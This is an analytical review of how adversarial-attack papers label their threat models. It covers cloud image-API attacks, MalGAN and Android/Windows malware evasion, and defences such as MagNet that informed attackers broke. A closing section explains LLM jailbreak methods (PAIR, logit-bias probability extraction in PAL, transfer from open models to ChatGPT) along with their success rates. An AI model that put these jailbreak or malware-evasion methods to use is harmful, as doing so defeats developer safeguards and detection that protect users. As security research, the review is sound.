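Wu and colleagues built an image-classification service, DeepAPI, and ran it on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with at most 1,000 queries each, and compared the results with attacks on local models. SimBA's success rate stayed at about 5%. The Square Attack succeeded less often on DeepAPI and needed more queries, and Bandits' success rate fell "significantly". The paper shows the size of these drops only in charts.

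DeepAPI runs in a real cloud but uses standard public models. Wu and colleagues used the commercial services of Google and Imagga only to measure response times. Their explanation for the lower success rates is plausible, but the comparison does not measure the effect of each mistake separately. An attacker who suspects that images are resized could also adapt, for example by changing whole blocks of pixels so that the pattern survives.

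In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) used gradient estimation to attack content-moderation models run by the company Clarifai. They succeeded on 95.2% of the images they had chosen, with about 200 queries and roughly a minute per image. Their study came years before the one by Wu and colleagues, who believed they were the first to study online attacks on cloud services.

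A query count also doesn't measure how long an attack takes. Wu and colleagues put a typical response time at 0.5 to 2 seconds, so the 301,056 queries for one full gradient would take between 42 hours and a week if sent one at a time. Sending 20 queries at once to Google cut the average to 56 milliseconds per query. At that rate, the full gradient would take less than five hours.

### Whether score access makes the label wrong

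Papernot and colleagues gave their black-box attacker access only to labels. By that standard, ZOO, Square and ODS-RGF are all wrongly called black-box. However, few later authors use that standard. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) defines a black-box attacker as one who can observe only the model's outputs, and divides black-box attacks into those that use scores and those that use labels. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of black-box attacks that includes both kinds, along with transfer attacks. NIST also counts score-based attacks as black-box.

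Calling these attacks mislabelled seems unfair. Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that the attacker sees confidence scores, and Tashiro and colleagues define score-based attacks before they use any. The label is accurate under their definitions, but it leaves out the attacker's access to scores.

Assuming access to scores is also realistic for many targets. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that commercial vision services often return confidence scores for the few most likely classes. Most score-based attacks assume more information than this. If the attacker wants the answer "dog" and "dog" is not among the classes returned, the attacker has no score to improve. When Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to a target that returned only its highest score, it mostly did worse than SignFlip, an attack that uses labels alone. Rounding can also hide small changes in a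 score. A service that reports two decimal places would return 0.90 for both 0.897 and 0.903, so the estimated slope would be zero.

Defenders need to know whether an attack relies on scores or only on labels. *Random Logit Scaling* defends against score-based attacks by multiplying all the model's raw outputs by the same random positive number before computing scores from them. This changes the scores but not which class comes first, so a label-only attacker would receive the same answers as before. A company that read only that the defence stops "black-box attacks" could easily miss this limitation.

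A more precise label takes only a few extra words. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) calls its setting "score-based query black-box", so readers know that the target returns confidence scores, and it allows at most 100 queries per image. The label does not show that the attacker also uses a generative model to edit the photographs.

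## Malware attacks called black-box that know the detector's features

Image classifiers take pixels as input, but malware detectors can use almost any measurable property of a program, and vendors have good reason to keep their choice of features secret. Some attacks labelled black-box nevertheless give the attacker the complete list of features. One example is MalGAN, the attack introduced in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017).

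### From a program to a list of features

A detector first has to turn each program into numbers. Hu and Tan did this by recording which of 160 functions in the operating system's *application programming interface* (API) a program calls. Programs use these functions to do things such as write a file. The result is a list of 160 digits, with a 1 for each function the program calls and a 0 for each one it doesn't.

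If the list covered only five functions, a piece of malware that calls the first and fourth would be encoded as 10010. An attack might change this to 11011 by adding calls to two functions that are common in harmless programs. Hu and Tan allow only additions, because removing a call can break the malware. For example, a program that no longer calls WriteFile can't write files in the normal way.

### How MalGAN works

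A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) normally consists of two neural networks that train against each other, one producing fakes and the other trying to spot them. In MalGAN, a generator alters the malware's feature lists and a surrogate model imitates the target. Training repeats five steps:

1. The generator takes the feature list of a real piece of malware and ten random numbers, and outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each of the 160 features. The random numbers let it produce different versions of the same malware.
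2. The attacker rounds these values to 0 or 1 and adds the 1s to the original list.
3. The target labels the altered lists and the lists of some harmless programs.
4. The surrogate trains on the target's labels, including the wrong ones.
5. The generator adjusts its weights so that the surrogate rates the altered malware as less likely to be malicious.

Step 2 amounts to m′ = m ∨ o′, where m is the original list, o′ is the generator's rounded output and ∨ gives a 1 wherever either list has a 1. Rounding would block the gradient in step 5, so the generator learns from max(m, o) instead, where o is the output before rounding.

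The surrogate keeps retraining on the generator's latest lists, so it stays accurate on the unusual inputs that the attack produces. Hu and Tan also tried an older gradient-based method with a surrogate trained only on the original programs. The target, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), still detected 90.96% of the altered test malware, so knowing the features was not enough to make an attack succeed.

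### What the attacker knows

Hu and Tan write that malware authors know only "what kind of features" the detector uses, and nothing about its algorithm or parameters. They argue that an attacker could discover the kind of features by changing the API names in a few programs and checking whether the detector's output changes.

Such a test might reveal that a detector looks at API calls, but the attacker in the experiments also knows which ones, because the generator and the surrogate use exactly the same 160 functions as the target. Finding that list by testing would be much harder, because adding or removing one function often leaves the label unchanged.

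The attacker also gets many answers from the detector. Hu and Tan do not count queries, but their figures suggest roughly 1.3 million in one set-up, where the attacker trains on about 32,000 pieces of malware and the detection rate takes about 40 passes through them to approach zero. Each query is an altered feature list, but a real antivirus product accepts files, so the attacker would also have to build a program for each query.

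In the notation of Demontis and colleagues, an attacker with separate training data has the knowledge (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). They call this black-box, while Biggio and Roli call it grey-box. NIST also lists knowledge of the features among its grey-box examples. The antivirus company Avira described MalGAN's assumptions as "greybox" in a blog post. *DeepTrust* (2025), a paper about defending Android phones, uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows exactly how the detector extracts its features, though that attacker also sees confidence scores.

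Hu and Tan state in their introduction that the attacker knows the features, so they make no false claim. But they use only the term "black-box" in the title and abstract. In the abstract, they explain that the attacker does not know the model, but they do not mention the features.

### Detection rates with shared and separate data

Hu and Tan downloaded 180,000 programs from one website, about 30% of them malware, and attacked six types of detector. In the first set of runs, the attacker and the detector had the same training set, while in the second, each had a different 40% of the programs. The table gives the share of test malware that each detector caught.

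| Detector | Same data: before | Same data: after | Separate data: before | Separate data: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38% | 0.19% | 94.95% | 0.80% |
| Logistic regression | 92.27% | 0.00% | 91.81% | 0.01% |
| Decision tree | 93.98% | 0.16% | 91.97% | 2.11% |
| Support vector machine | 93.13% | 0.00% | 92.78% | 0.00% |
| Neural network | 94.89% | 0.00% | 94.40% | 0.00% |
| Vote of all five | 95.64% | 0.00% | 94.45% | 0.00% |

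The detectors did only slightly better when the attacker didn't have their training set. But the attacker's separate set came from the same website, so its data was still identically distributed. Hu and Tan expect the collections of real attackers and antivirus companies to overlap partly, and conclude that actual performance would fall between the results for shared and separate training sets. That holds only if the programs outside the overlap are as similar as those in the experiment's separate sets.

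The attacker had the target's feature list in every run, so the experiment can't show how much that list helped. Hu and Tan also didn't turn the altered lists of digits back into programs and check that they still worked. The near-zero detection rates therefore apply to the lists of digits, and the attack could add any number of functions to them.

### The follow-up by Kawai and colleagues

Kawai and colleagues objected to several of these assumptions in *Improved MalGAN* (2019). According to *Notes on the paper "Improved MalGAN"*, a summary on the Chinese programming site CSDN, they objected mainly to the shared API list. Developers draw up such a list from their training programs, so an attacker who has it must know something about the training data, which seemed unrealistic. A conference poster from the same year, *Training GANs to Generate Adversarial Examples Against Malware Classification*,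 also criticised the assumption that attackers can identify the whole feature space.

Kawai and colleagues took the attacker's API list and the detector's from different sets of programs. They also ran the detector as a separate program and used all the APIs they found instead of a small selection. They trained the detector on 36,265 pieces of malware and 26,127 harmless programs, but gave the attacker one piece of malware and 44 harmless programs. They reasoned that a real attacker would want to disguise one particular piece of malware.

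The attack could still evade the detectors, and did so more easily when it had more features to change. But the altered malware then called far more functions than a realistic program would. Penalising large changes reduced the number to about 250 after 30 rounds of training, but made the training less stable.

This attacker still knows that the detector uses API calls, but has only an approximate list of them. The tuple becomes (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), which Biggio and Roli call zero-knowledge. The original MalGAN and its follow-up are both called "black-box", even though the difference between X and X̂ was a main reason for the second paper. Kawai and colleagues changed so many other things that comparing their results with Hu and Tan's would not show how much the exact list helped the attacker.

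### Why features matter more than pixels

An attacker who changes a pixel in an image directly changes the classifier's input, apart from effects such as resizing and compression. With malware, how a change to the file affects the input depends on which features the detector uses. One detector may use raw bytes, another API calls, and a third a graph of the order in which parts of the program can run. A change to the file's bytes may therefore alter the first detector's input but not the third's.

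The attacker must also turn the altered features back into a file. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that feature extraction is reversible for images but generally not for malware. Many programs can produce the same feature list, and some lists correspond to no working program. Researchers call this the *inverse mapping problem*. Altered malware is useless to the attacker if it crashes, whereas an altered photograph may look slightly odd and still serve its purpose.

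Knowing the features helps with both difficulties, because the attacker can choose changes that the detector will register and that leave the program working.

### Success with and without the target's features

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how knowing a detector's features affects Android malware attacks. Their attack practises on a surrogate detector, learning by trial and error which harmless code to add and when to try the result on the target. It then applies this strategy to new malware, querying the target at most 20 times per sample and receiving only a label each time. The researchers tested seven types of detector with three feature sets, always training the surrogate and the target on different apps.

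The table compares this attack with a plain transfer attack built on the same surrogates.

| What differs, besides the training apps | Success with queries | Success by transfer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Period the training apps came from | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Type of model | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| Features | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| All three | 73.0% | 41.3% |

When the attacker could make queries, having the wrong features lowered its success rate by 17.8 percentage points, nearly twice as much as having the wrong type of model. McFadden and colleagues call the attacker black-box in every row, so the label covers attacks with success rates from 73.0% to 96.6%.

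Knowing the detector's features may help an attacker more than these losses indicate, because the three feature sets overlap. One is a subset of another, and the third shares all its features except those about API calls. The losses were largest when either the attacker or the detector used the smallest set, with 379 features, and the other used a set of 10,000 or more. An attacker who trains on the small set learns to change only a fraction of the features the larger detector uses. When the attacker trains on a larger set and the detector uses the small one, many of the attacker's changes have no effect on the detector.

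Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, compared detectors with much less in common. They altered Windows malware to evade MalConv, a neural network that takes a program's raw bytes, and its detection rate fell from 80% to 38%. They then gave the same files to a random forest that uses summary statistics, such as how often each byte value occurs, and its detection rate fell only from 77% to 74%. Malware altered against the random forest had no effect on MalConv's detection rate. The two detectors also differ in model type, so the weak transfer can't be attributed to features alone, but the attacks lost far more of their effect between detectors than any in the Android study.

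Even a rough idea of a detector's features can matter. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes its attacker as "zero-knowledge black-box", then explains that this attacker knows the target analyses programs without running them and represents them as graphs. Two of the paper's three research detectors work this way, and the label-only attack succeeded against them 96.84% and 99.27% of the time when the detectors allowed 1% false alarms. It succeeded only 31.41% of the time against the third, MalConv, which uses raw bytes.

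The success rate against MalConv rose to 95.18% after the researchers restricted the attack to the 25 types of added instruction most common in earlier successes against it. An attacker who starts with wrong assumptions about the features can therefore recover, but this one did so using results from previous attacks on the same target. The abstract's statement that success rates mostly exceeded 95% includes the improved figure.

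### Some knowledge of features and data

*The Power of MEME* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2023) states such assumptions more openly. In its threat model, the attacker has "black-box access" to the target, which returns only labels. The attacker also has some knowledge of the training data's distribution, and may know some of the features if the target is a research classifier, but not if it is an antivirus product.

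In the experiments, the attacker's "some knowledge" was extensive. For the three research classifiers, each surrogate used the same feature set as its target and had 200,000 additional training examples from unused parts of the same public collections. Training also used 2,048 queries to the target. The surrogates agreed with their targets on 97% to 99% of programs. Much of this agreement probably came from the shared features and data, although Rigaki and Garcia emphasise how few queries it took.

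The attack also worked without knowledge of the target's features. It evaded Microsoft Defender, the antivirus included with Windows, 59% of the time, and its success rates across all four targets ranged from 32% to 73%. The surrogate for Defender used a public feature set and data nearly five years old. Random changes evaded Defender 40% of the time, so much of the attack's success against it required no knowledge of its features. Across the four targets, adding a surrogate improved the learned attack by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

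### Commercial antivirus products

Ling and colleagues found a much larger gap between research detectors and commercial products. Their attack succeeded between 11.29% and 74.97% of the time against five antivirus products, compared with more than 95% in most tests on the research detectors. Unknown features are only one possible reason, since commercial products also combine several detection methods, such as checking files against signatures of known malware. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that most of the ten leading products it examined resisted the altered malware well, but some other products were highly vulnerable.

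Attackers can learn about an antivirus product by querying it, so a vendor can't rely on secrecy alone. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026) studied 11 antivirus products and found that their decisions depended largely on a few small regions of each file. The researchers' tool for predicting these regions helped altered malware evade the products 83.78% of the time on average. This partly supports Hu and Tan's argument that attackers can find out what a detector uses, although knowing which bytes matter is different from having the feature list. If an attacker must query the product to learn its features, a fair account of the attack would include those queries.

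## Defences tested against attackers who did not know of them

Papers about defences can make the opposite mistake to the attack papers above, using a label that suggests a stronger attacker than the one they tested. In 2017 and 2018, several teams reported that their defence withstood "grey-box" or even "white-box" attacks. The attacker in these tests had every parameter of the classifier but did not know about the defence in front of it. Other researchers soon cut the accuracy of these defences to about zero.

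### Three levels of knowledge about a defence

Suppose the company with the animal classifier adds a detector, a second program that rejects photographs that look tampered with. Carlini and Wagner, who tested ten detectors in 2017, distinguished three attackers:

- The *zero-knowledge* attacker is the unaware attacker, also called oblivious, who attacks the bare classifier.
- The *limited-knowledge* attacker knows what kind of detector the company uses and how the company trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.
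- The *perfect-knowledge* attacker has the detector's parameters as well.

These levels describe only what the attacker knows about the defence. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, lists them separately from white-box, grey-box and black-box, terms it uses only for what the attacker knows about the classifier.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse against the unaware attacker than their designers had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images. None of the ten withstood the perfect-knowledge attacker.

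The simplest of the ten defences blurs the image before passing it to the classifier, replacing each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. Blurring stopped 80% of the unaware attacker's examples from fooling the classifier when they had only just fooled it without the blur. But averaging is the same kind of calculation as a layer of the network, so an attacker who knows about the blur can compute the gradient through the blur and the classifier together. Carlini and Wagner found that this attacker needed no more distortion than against the undefended classifier.

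### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) protects classifiers with *autoencoders*, networks that learn to reproduce their input from a simpler internal representation. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary images should copy ordinary images well and tampered ones badly. If the copy differs too much from the original, a detector rejects the image. Otherwise, the classifier receives the copy, which should no longer contain small perturbations.

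Meng and Chen assume that every attacker has the classifier's parameters. Their "black-box" attacker lacks the parameters of their defence, MagNet. Their "grey-box" attacker also lacks these parameters but knows everything else about MagNet, including its structure and training set. Read literally, the black-box definition covers the grey-box attacker too. The experiments are clearer, since the black-box attacks target the classifier alone, as if MagNet did not exist. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) calls this setting "oblivious" and notes that MagNet does less well even in this setting against attacks that use a different measure of distortion.

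Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack, the strongest in the black-box tests, reduced the undefended classifiers to 0% accuracy. With MagNet, accuracy under the same attack was 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10, with rejected images counted as correct. Meng and Chen acknowledged that an attacker with MagNet's parameters would defeat it. They hoped instead to defend against grey-box attacks by treating the parameters like a cryptographic key. Their method was to train many autoencoders and pick one at random for each image, so that the attacker could not know which one to fool.

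The MagNet paper tested random selection among eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10, with no detectors. Examples built to fool one autoencoder almost always fooled it, but failed on the other seven more than 90% of the time. When MagNet chose an autoencoder at random, accuracy was 80% to 82%. This is about what we would expect if the attack always beat the targeted autoencoder and accuracy with the other seven was 93%, since seven-eighths of 93% is 81%.

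The attacker in this test had grey-box knowledge but used it poorly, attacking one autoencoder at a time. Meng and Chen pointed out that a real attacker would have to fool the whole collection, but they did not try such an attack. Six months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran a similar one in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for changes that fooled the classifier behind all of them and passed detectors stricter than the defender's.

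Carlini and Wagner then tested the altered images on a MagNet with different autoencoders. The attack produced their chosen wrong class 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The changes to the images were still small, though 37% and 50% larger, respectively, than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. Carlini and Wagner had to train the defender's models themselves, and to rebuild the CIFAR-10 version from the MagNet paper's description because the released code lacked it. But their attacker never had the defender's parameters, so they broke MagNet under its own grey-box threat model. Keeping the parameters secret did not help, because images that fooled 32 autoencoders also fooled ones the attacker had never seen.

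### Gradients that a defence hides

MagNet's autoencoders are ordinary neural networks, so an attacker can compute gradients through a copy of them. Some defences make gradients much harder to compute, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that many of these defences don't make the classifier any harder to fool.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest of eight brightness levels between 0 and 1. Pixels of 0.60 and 0.61 both become 0.571. Because such a tiny change has no effect, back-propagation gives a gradient of zero, and an attack that follows the gradient cannot take its first step. But a pixel of 0.65 becomes 0.714, so slightly larger changes can still alter the classifier's input. The attacker just cannot use the gradient to choose them.

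An attacker who knows about the rounding can get the direction back. Call the defence g and the classifier's loss f. Rounding barely alters the picture, so g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can pretend that g does nothing when computing the gradient:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker runs the image through the real defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, and uses that gradient to change the original. The gradient is only approximate, so the attack may need more steps. Athalye and colleagues call the general method *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). It works with any differentiable function that roughly approximates the defence.

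Randomness can also hide a gradient. If the defence shifts or resizes each image at random, the gradient for one random choice may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many choices, which requires knowing what kinds of change the defence makes but not which one it will make next. The designers of one random-resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient in this way and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

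The unaware attacker can use neither method. This attacker computes the gradient of f(x), but the system that receives the image is f(g(x)).

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. One sign of hidden gradients is that a transfer attack works better than a direct one, as happened when Papernot and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained digit classifier. One of the seven defences, which recoded pixel values as strings of 0s and 1s, had 80% accuracy under its designers' direct attack but 67% under a transfer attack. An attack using BPDA lowered it to 30%.

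An attacker who knows the defence can still fail. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which does not hide gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the same study. An informed attack can also fail because it is poorly designed. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked a detector that measures how much a randomised network's answers vary, the detector caught 60% of their adversarial examples. With a better loss function, they succeeded 98% of the time. A failed attack by a fully informed attacker is therefore weak evidence for a defence unless the attacker tried hard.

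### Image transformations

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five ways of changing an image before classification. The two most original are random and make gradients hard to compute. One discards about half the pixels at random and fills the gaps with the smoothest picture that fits the rest. The other, *image quilting*, rebuilds the image from a stock of a million small patches of clean photographs, so the result contains none of the attacker's pixels.

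"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" defines a grey-box attacker as one who has the classifier's architecture and parameters but "is unaware of the defense strategy". Meng and Chen tested the same kind of attacker and called it black-box. Meng and Chen's grey-box attacker knows the full design of the defence, so the grey-box results in the two papers are for attackers with different levels of knowledge.

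Guo and colleagues also use their own terms inconsistently. In one experiment, they retrain the classifier on transformed images and give the attacker the retrained network, but not the transformations applied during the test. They call this grey-box in the heading and "the white-box setting" in a sentence under it.

In their introduction, they criticise some earlier defences for violating Kerckhoffs' principle and say they want defences that still work when the attacker has information about the defence. Their threat model assumes a less informed attacker, who gets at most the retrained network in the experiments. They argue that randomness and the lack of a usable gradient would make the defences hard to beat even for an attacker who knew them. This was a reasonable hypothesis in 2017, but they did not test it.

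According to the abstract, the best defences stop 60% of grey-box attacks and 90% of black-box ones. Without retraining, averaging the classifier's answers over 30 random crops gave 40% to 60% accuracy in the grey-box tests, and the two new methods gave 30% to 40%. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered images was 76%. Athalye and colleagues reproduced accuracy above 60% for the strongest defences under the smallest changes, then attacked with BPDA and averaging. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class every time. (They give the size of the change as 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in a table. The smaller figure fits the limit of 1% of the image's overall magnitude.)

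Athalye and colleagues say that they attacked each defence under its own paper's threat model. This is doubtful for the defences of Guo and colleagues, whose paper defines the attacker as unaware of the defence. The attack refuted the broader claim that these defences would resist an attacker who knew about them, but by the rule that a break must stay within the defender's stated limits, it did not refute the reported accuracies. Athalye and colleagues add in a footnote, citing correspondence with the defence's designers, that the defence may be stronger if the attacker lacks full details of the quilting.

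### Two defences presented as white-box

In 2018, the computer-vision conference CVPR accepted papers on two defences whose designers described their test attacks as white-box. In one, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) replaced about 0.1% of an image's pixels, mostly in the background, with randomly chosen neighbours, and then smoothed the result. They knew that attackers could differentiate through earlier defences, so they chose an operation with no useful gradient.

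Prakash and colleagues define white-box attacks as those in which the attacker can see the classifier's weights, and black-box attacks as those without access to the model. They call the attacks in their main results white-box. In the caption of a later table, which covers four of the same attack methods, they call the attacks black-box and explain that the attacker is "not aware of the defense techniques". This contradicts their own definition, so the claim is false by the standard set out earlier. It is fairly harmless, though, because the caption is also the paper's clearest statement of what the attacker lacked.

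*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes the other defence, which passes each image through a network that estimates the attacker's changes and subtracts them. Earlier denoisers were trained to restore the original pixels, but the small errors that remained grew as they passed through the classifier. Liao and colleagues instead trained theirs to restore the classifier's internal responses or its outputs. A version of this defence beat 106 other teams in a 2017 competition.

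Liao and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker builds it on the "target model". Their target model is the classifier without the denoiser, so an attack can fit this definition even though the attacker doesn't know about the denoiser. They acknowledge in a footnote that the attacks "should be called oblivious" in Carlini and Wagner's terms, but in the abstract they claim, without this qualification, that the defence makes the model more robust to white-box attacks. They had also trained the denoiser on both of the attack methods used in the white-box test, applied to the same networks, so the defender knew a great deal about the attacker.

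Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced both defences to 0% accuracy on ImageNet without changing any pixel value by more than 4/255. They needed BPDA to attack Pixel Deflection. The attack succeeded 97% of the time, where success meant that the classifier gave the chosen wrong class in nine of ten random runs. For the denoiser, they only needed to run ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, which produced the chosen wrong class every time. The original test could have used the same gradient, but it left the denoiser out of the calculation.

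The table compares the unaware attacker in each original test with the later attacker who knew the defence.

| Defence | Label for the unaware attacker | Accuracy against that attacker | Accuracy once the attacker knew the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet, MNIST | Black-box | 99.5% | About 1% or less |
| MagNet, CIFAR-10 | Black-box | 93.7% | 0% |
| Image transformations | Grey-box | Over 60% | 0% |
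| Pixel Deflection | White-box, once black-box | 81.5% to 98.0% | 0% |
| Guided denoiser | White-box | 75.2% | 0% |

The accuracies in different rows are not comparable. For example, Pixel Deflection's figures cover only images that the classifier got right before the attack, and take a majority vote over ten runs. But the unaware attacker had the classifier's weights in every row, and the four teams between them used all three labels for this attacker. The confusion continued in later work, where *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) again calls the unaware attacker black-box, though its threat model also includes an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

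### Black-box attacks that know the defence

A paper can also leave unstated that its attacker knows of the defence. For example, in the contributions list of their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner say that they broke all the detection methods in the white-box "(and black-box)" setting. Their black-box attacker is the limited-knowledge one, who knows which defence is in place and how the defender trained it.

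Among other targets, Carlini and Wagner attacked the digit classifier that had been retrained to flag adversarial images. They split the training set in half, trained one protected classifier on each half, and gave the attacker full access to one of them. Adversarial examples built on that classifier fooled the other 98% of the time, with only 4% more distortion than the same transfer attack needed between two unprotected classifiers. The attacker so had closely matched training data and knew how the defence was trained. Against another detector, the "black-box" attacker also had the classifier itself and lacked only the detector's parameters and half of the training data.

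Carlini and Wagner define the setting before they use it, so their claim is not false. But a reader who saw only "black-box" could easily assume the attacker knew nothing about the detector. When they attacked MagNet later that year, they followed Meng and Chen in calling an attacker with much the same knowledge "grey-box".

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge. An unaware attacker fooled the retrained digit classifier less than 1% of the time, but also used less than half as much distortion as the informed attacker. The MagNet results give another rough indication. On MNIST, the success rate rose from 0.5% when the attack did not account for MagNet to 99% when the attacker trained copies of it. The informed attack could again make larger changes, but the gap is so wide that knowing the design must have helped a great deal.

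### Whether real attackers know the defence

Liao and colleagues justified their priorities by saying that white-box attacks are less likely in practice. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) develop this into a more general objection in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, arguing that researchers let attackers assume almost anything but expect defences to be nearly perfect, and that this has held back defences that would be useful as one layer of a larger system.

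The main example Eykholt and colleagues give is a published attack on a program that flags hospital staff who look at patients' records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse with full access to the program, and Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get that access and hide the requests. Even the version with partial knowledge assumes, by their estimate, that the attacker knows roughly 24,700 of the week's 82,500 record accesses, whereas a doctor would see about 140. They also point out that attackers usually have to probe a system first, and that this is often easy to spot. A defender could stop many attacks at that stage, but the usual assumption of a fully informed attacker with unlimited queries rules out such a defence.

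The reply rests on Kerckhoffs' principle, under which a defender may keep only secrets that are easy to replace. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers must not be able to extract the secret by querying the system. Random choices made afresh for each image can qualify, but the existence of a denoiser does not, because the company needs a new defence once it leaks. Even without a leak, an attacker could begin to suspect a denoiser after noticing that images that fool a private copy of the classifier fail on the real service. Athalye and Carlini also argue that any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence, and that another scheme that stops only unaware attackers is no advance because many earlier ones already do so.

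Carlini and Wagner included an attacker unaware of the defence only to show that some defences failed even against such a weak opponent. Carlini and colleagues report that the two now regret not explaining this, and ask others to stop citing the Carlini and Wagner paper in support of that threat model.

Eykholt and colleagues make a good case against assuming that attackers can get hold of private models. Their case gives little support to the tests in this section, which assumed that attackers had the private model and withheld only the defence. Someone who had stolen a company's weights would probably have seen the code that cleans the images too. An attacker is more likely to have the model without knowing of the defence when a company puts a private filter in front of a classifier with published weights. Many attackers might then download the classifier and run a standard attack without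 suspecting that there is a filter. Accuracy against an unaware attacker is a fair estimate of how well the filter would work against these people, at least until one of them investigates why the attack is failing.

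## Attacks on language models called black-box

A chatbot user seems to have clear black-box access, because they type text and read the answer while the company keeps the parameters, training data and any filters private. But papers also use the label when the attacker sees some of the model's internal probabilities, can change how it picks its words, or owns a model trained on the target's answers.

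Most of these attacks are *jailbreaks*, inputs that make a model comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. An attack succeeds when the model gives a harmful answer to a harmful request.

### What the attacker gets from the interface

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Programs use a company's model through an API, which may return only the text, or may also include the probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually as logarithms (*log probabilities*).

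PAIR, the attack introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), uses only the text of the target model's replies. It sends the target at most 90 queries per harmful request. It also needs a second language model to write the prompts and a third to judge the replies, but the attacker can use publicly available models for both. PAIR succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-3.5, 48% against GPT-4 and 73% against Google's Gemini-Pro, but at most 3% against two of Anthropic's Claude models.

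*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) describes an attacker who cannot see the target's internals, training data or *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions). The attacker submits each finished request once, but may use other models to prepare it. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) claims a "strict black-box scenario", yet for attacks through a web page it assumes that the attacker knows the target's chat template, the hidden format that separates one speaker's turn from the next. It adds that many templates are public and that an attacker could infer others.

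Papers disagree on whether black-box access includes token probabilities. *TASO* (2025) includes them and notes that OpenAI's API returns up to 20 per step. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) calls attacks that use them "grey-box", and *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes them as "partial internal access".

An attack's success also depends on how many token probabilities the attacker can see. *JULI* (2025) tested an attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and scored how much harmful information the answers contained. The score was 0.39 without an attack and 3.44 with white-box access. In the setting the paper calls black-box, the score was 3.05 when the attacker saw the probabilities of about 128,000 tokens, 2.67 with 50 and 2.21 with five.

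Some APIs also let users change how the model picks tokens. *Temperature* controls how random the choice is, and *logit bias* raises or lowers the raw score of a token the user specifies. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) showed that logit bias can reveal hidden probabilities. At the time, OpenAI's API returned only the five highest probabilities, but an attacker could raise another token's score by a known amount until it appeared in the list, then correct for the increase. The paper's RAL attack uses these probabilities to guide a random search, much as query attacks on image classifiers use confidence scores.

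Sitawarin and colleagues' main attack, PAL, adds a surrogate with open weights, Vicuna-7B. The abstract calls the setting "black-box query-only" and mentions the surrogate in the next sentence. They tested PAL and RAL, which has no surrogate, on Llama-2-7B, giving the attacker only what OpenAI's API would provide. With a limit of 25,000 queries per request, RAL succeeded on 26% of 50 harmful requests and PAL on 48%. The surrogate nearly doubled the success rate of an attack that already had access to probabilities and logit bias. The paper's table of threat models lists both attacks as "black-box".

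### Transfer from open models to ChatGPT

In the best-known attack of this kind, the attacker prepares the prompts without querying the target. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used full access to open models to prepare jailbreaks, then tried them on commercial models they called black-box. Some of these open models were versions of Vicuna, a model trained on answers from ChatGPT. The table gives success rates on 388 harmful requests.

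| Surrogates | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
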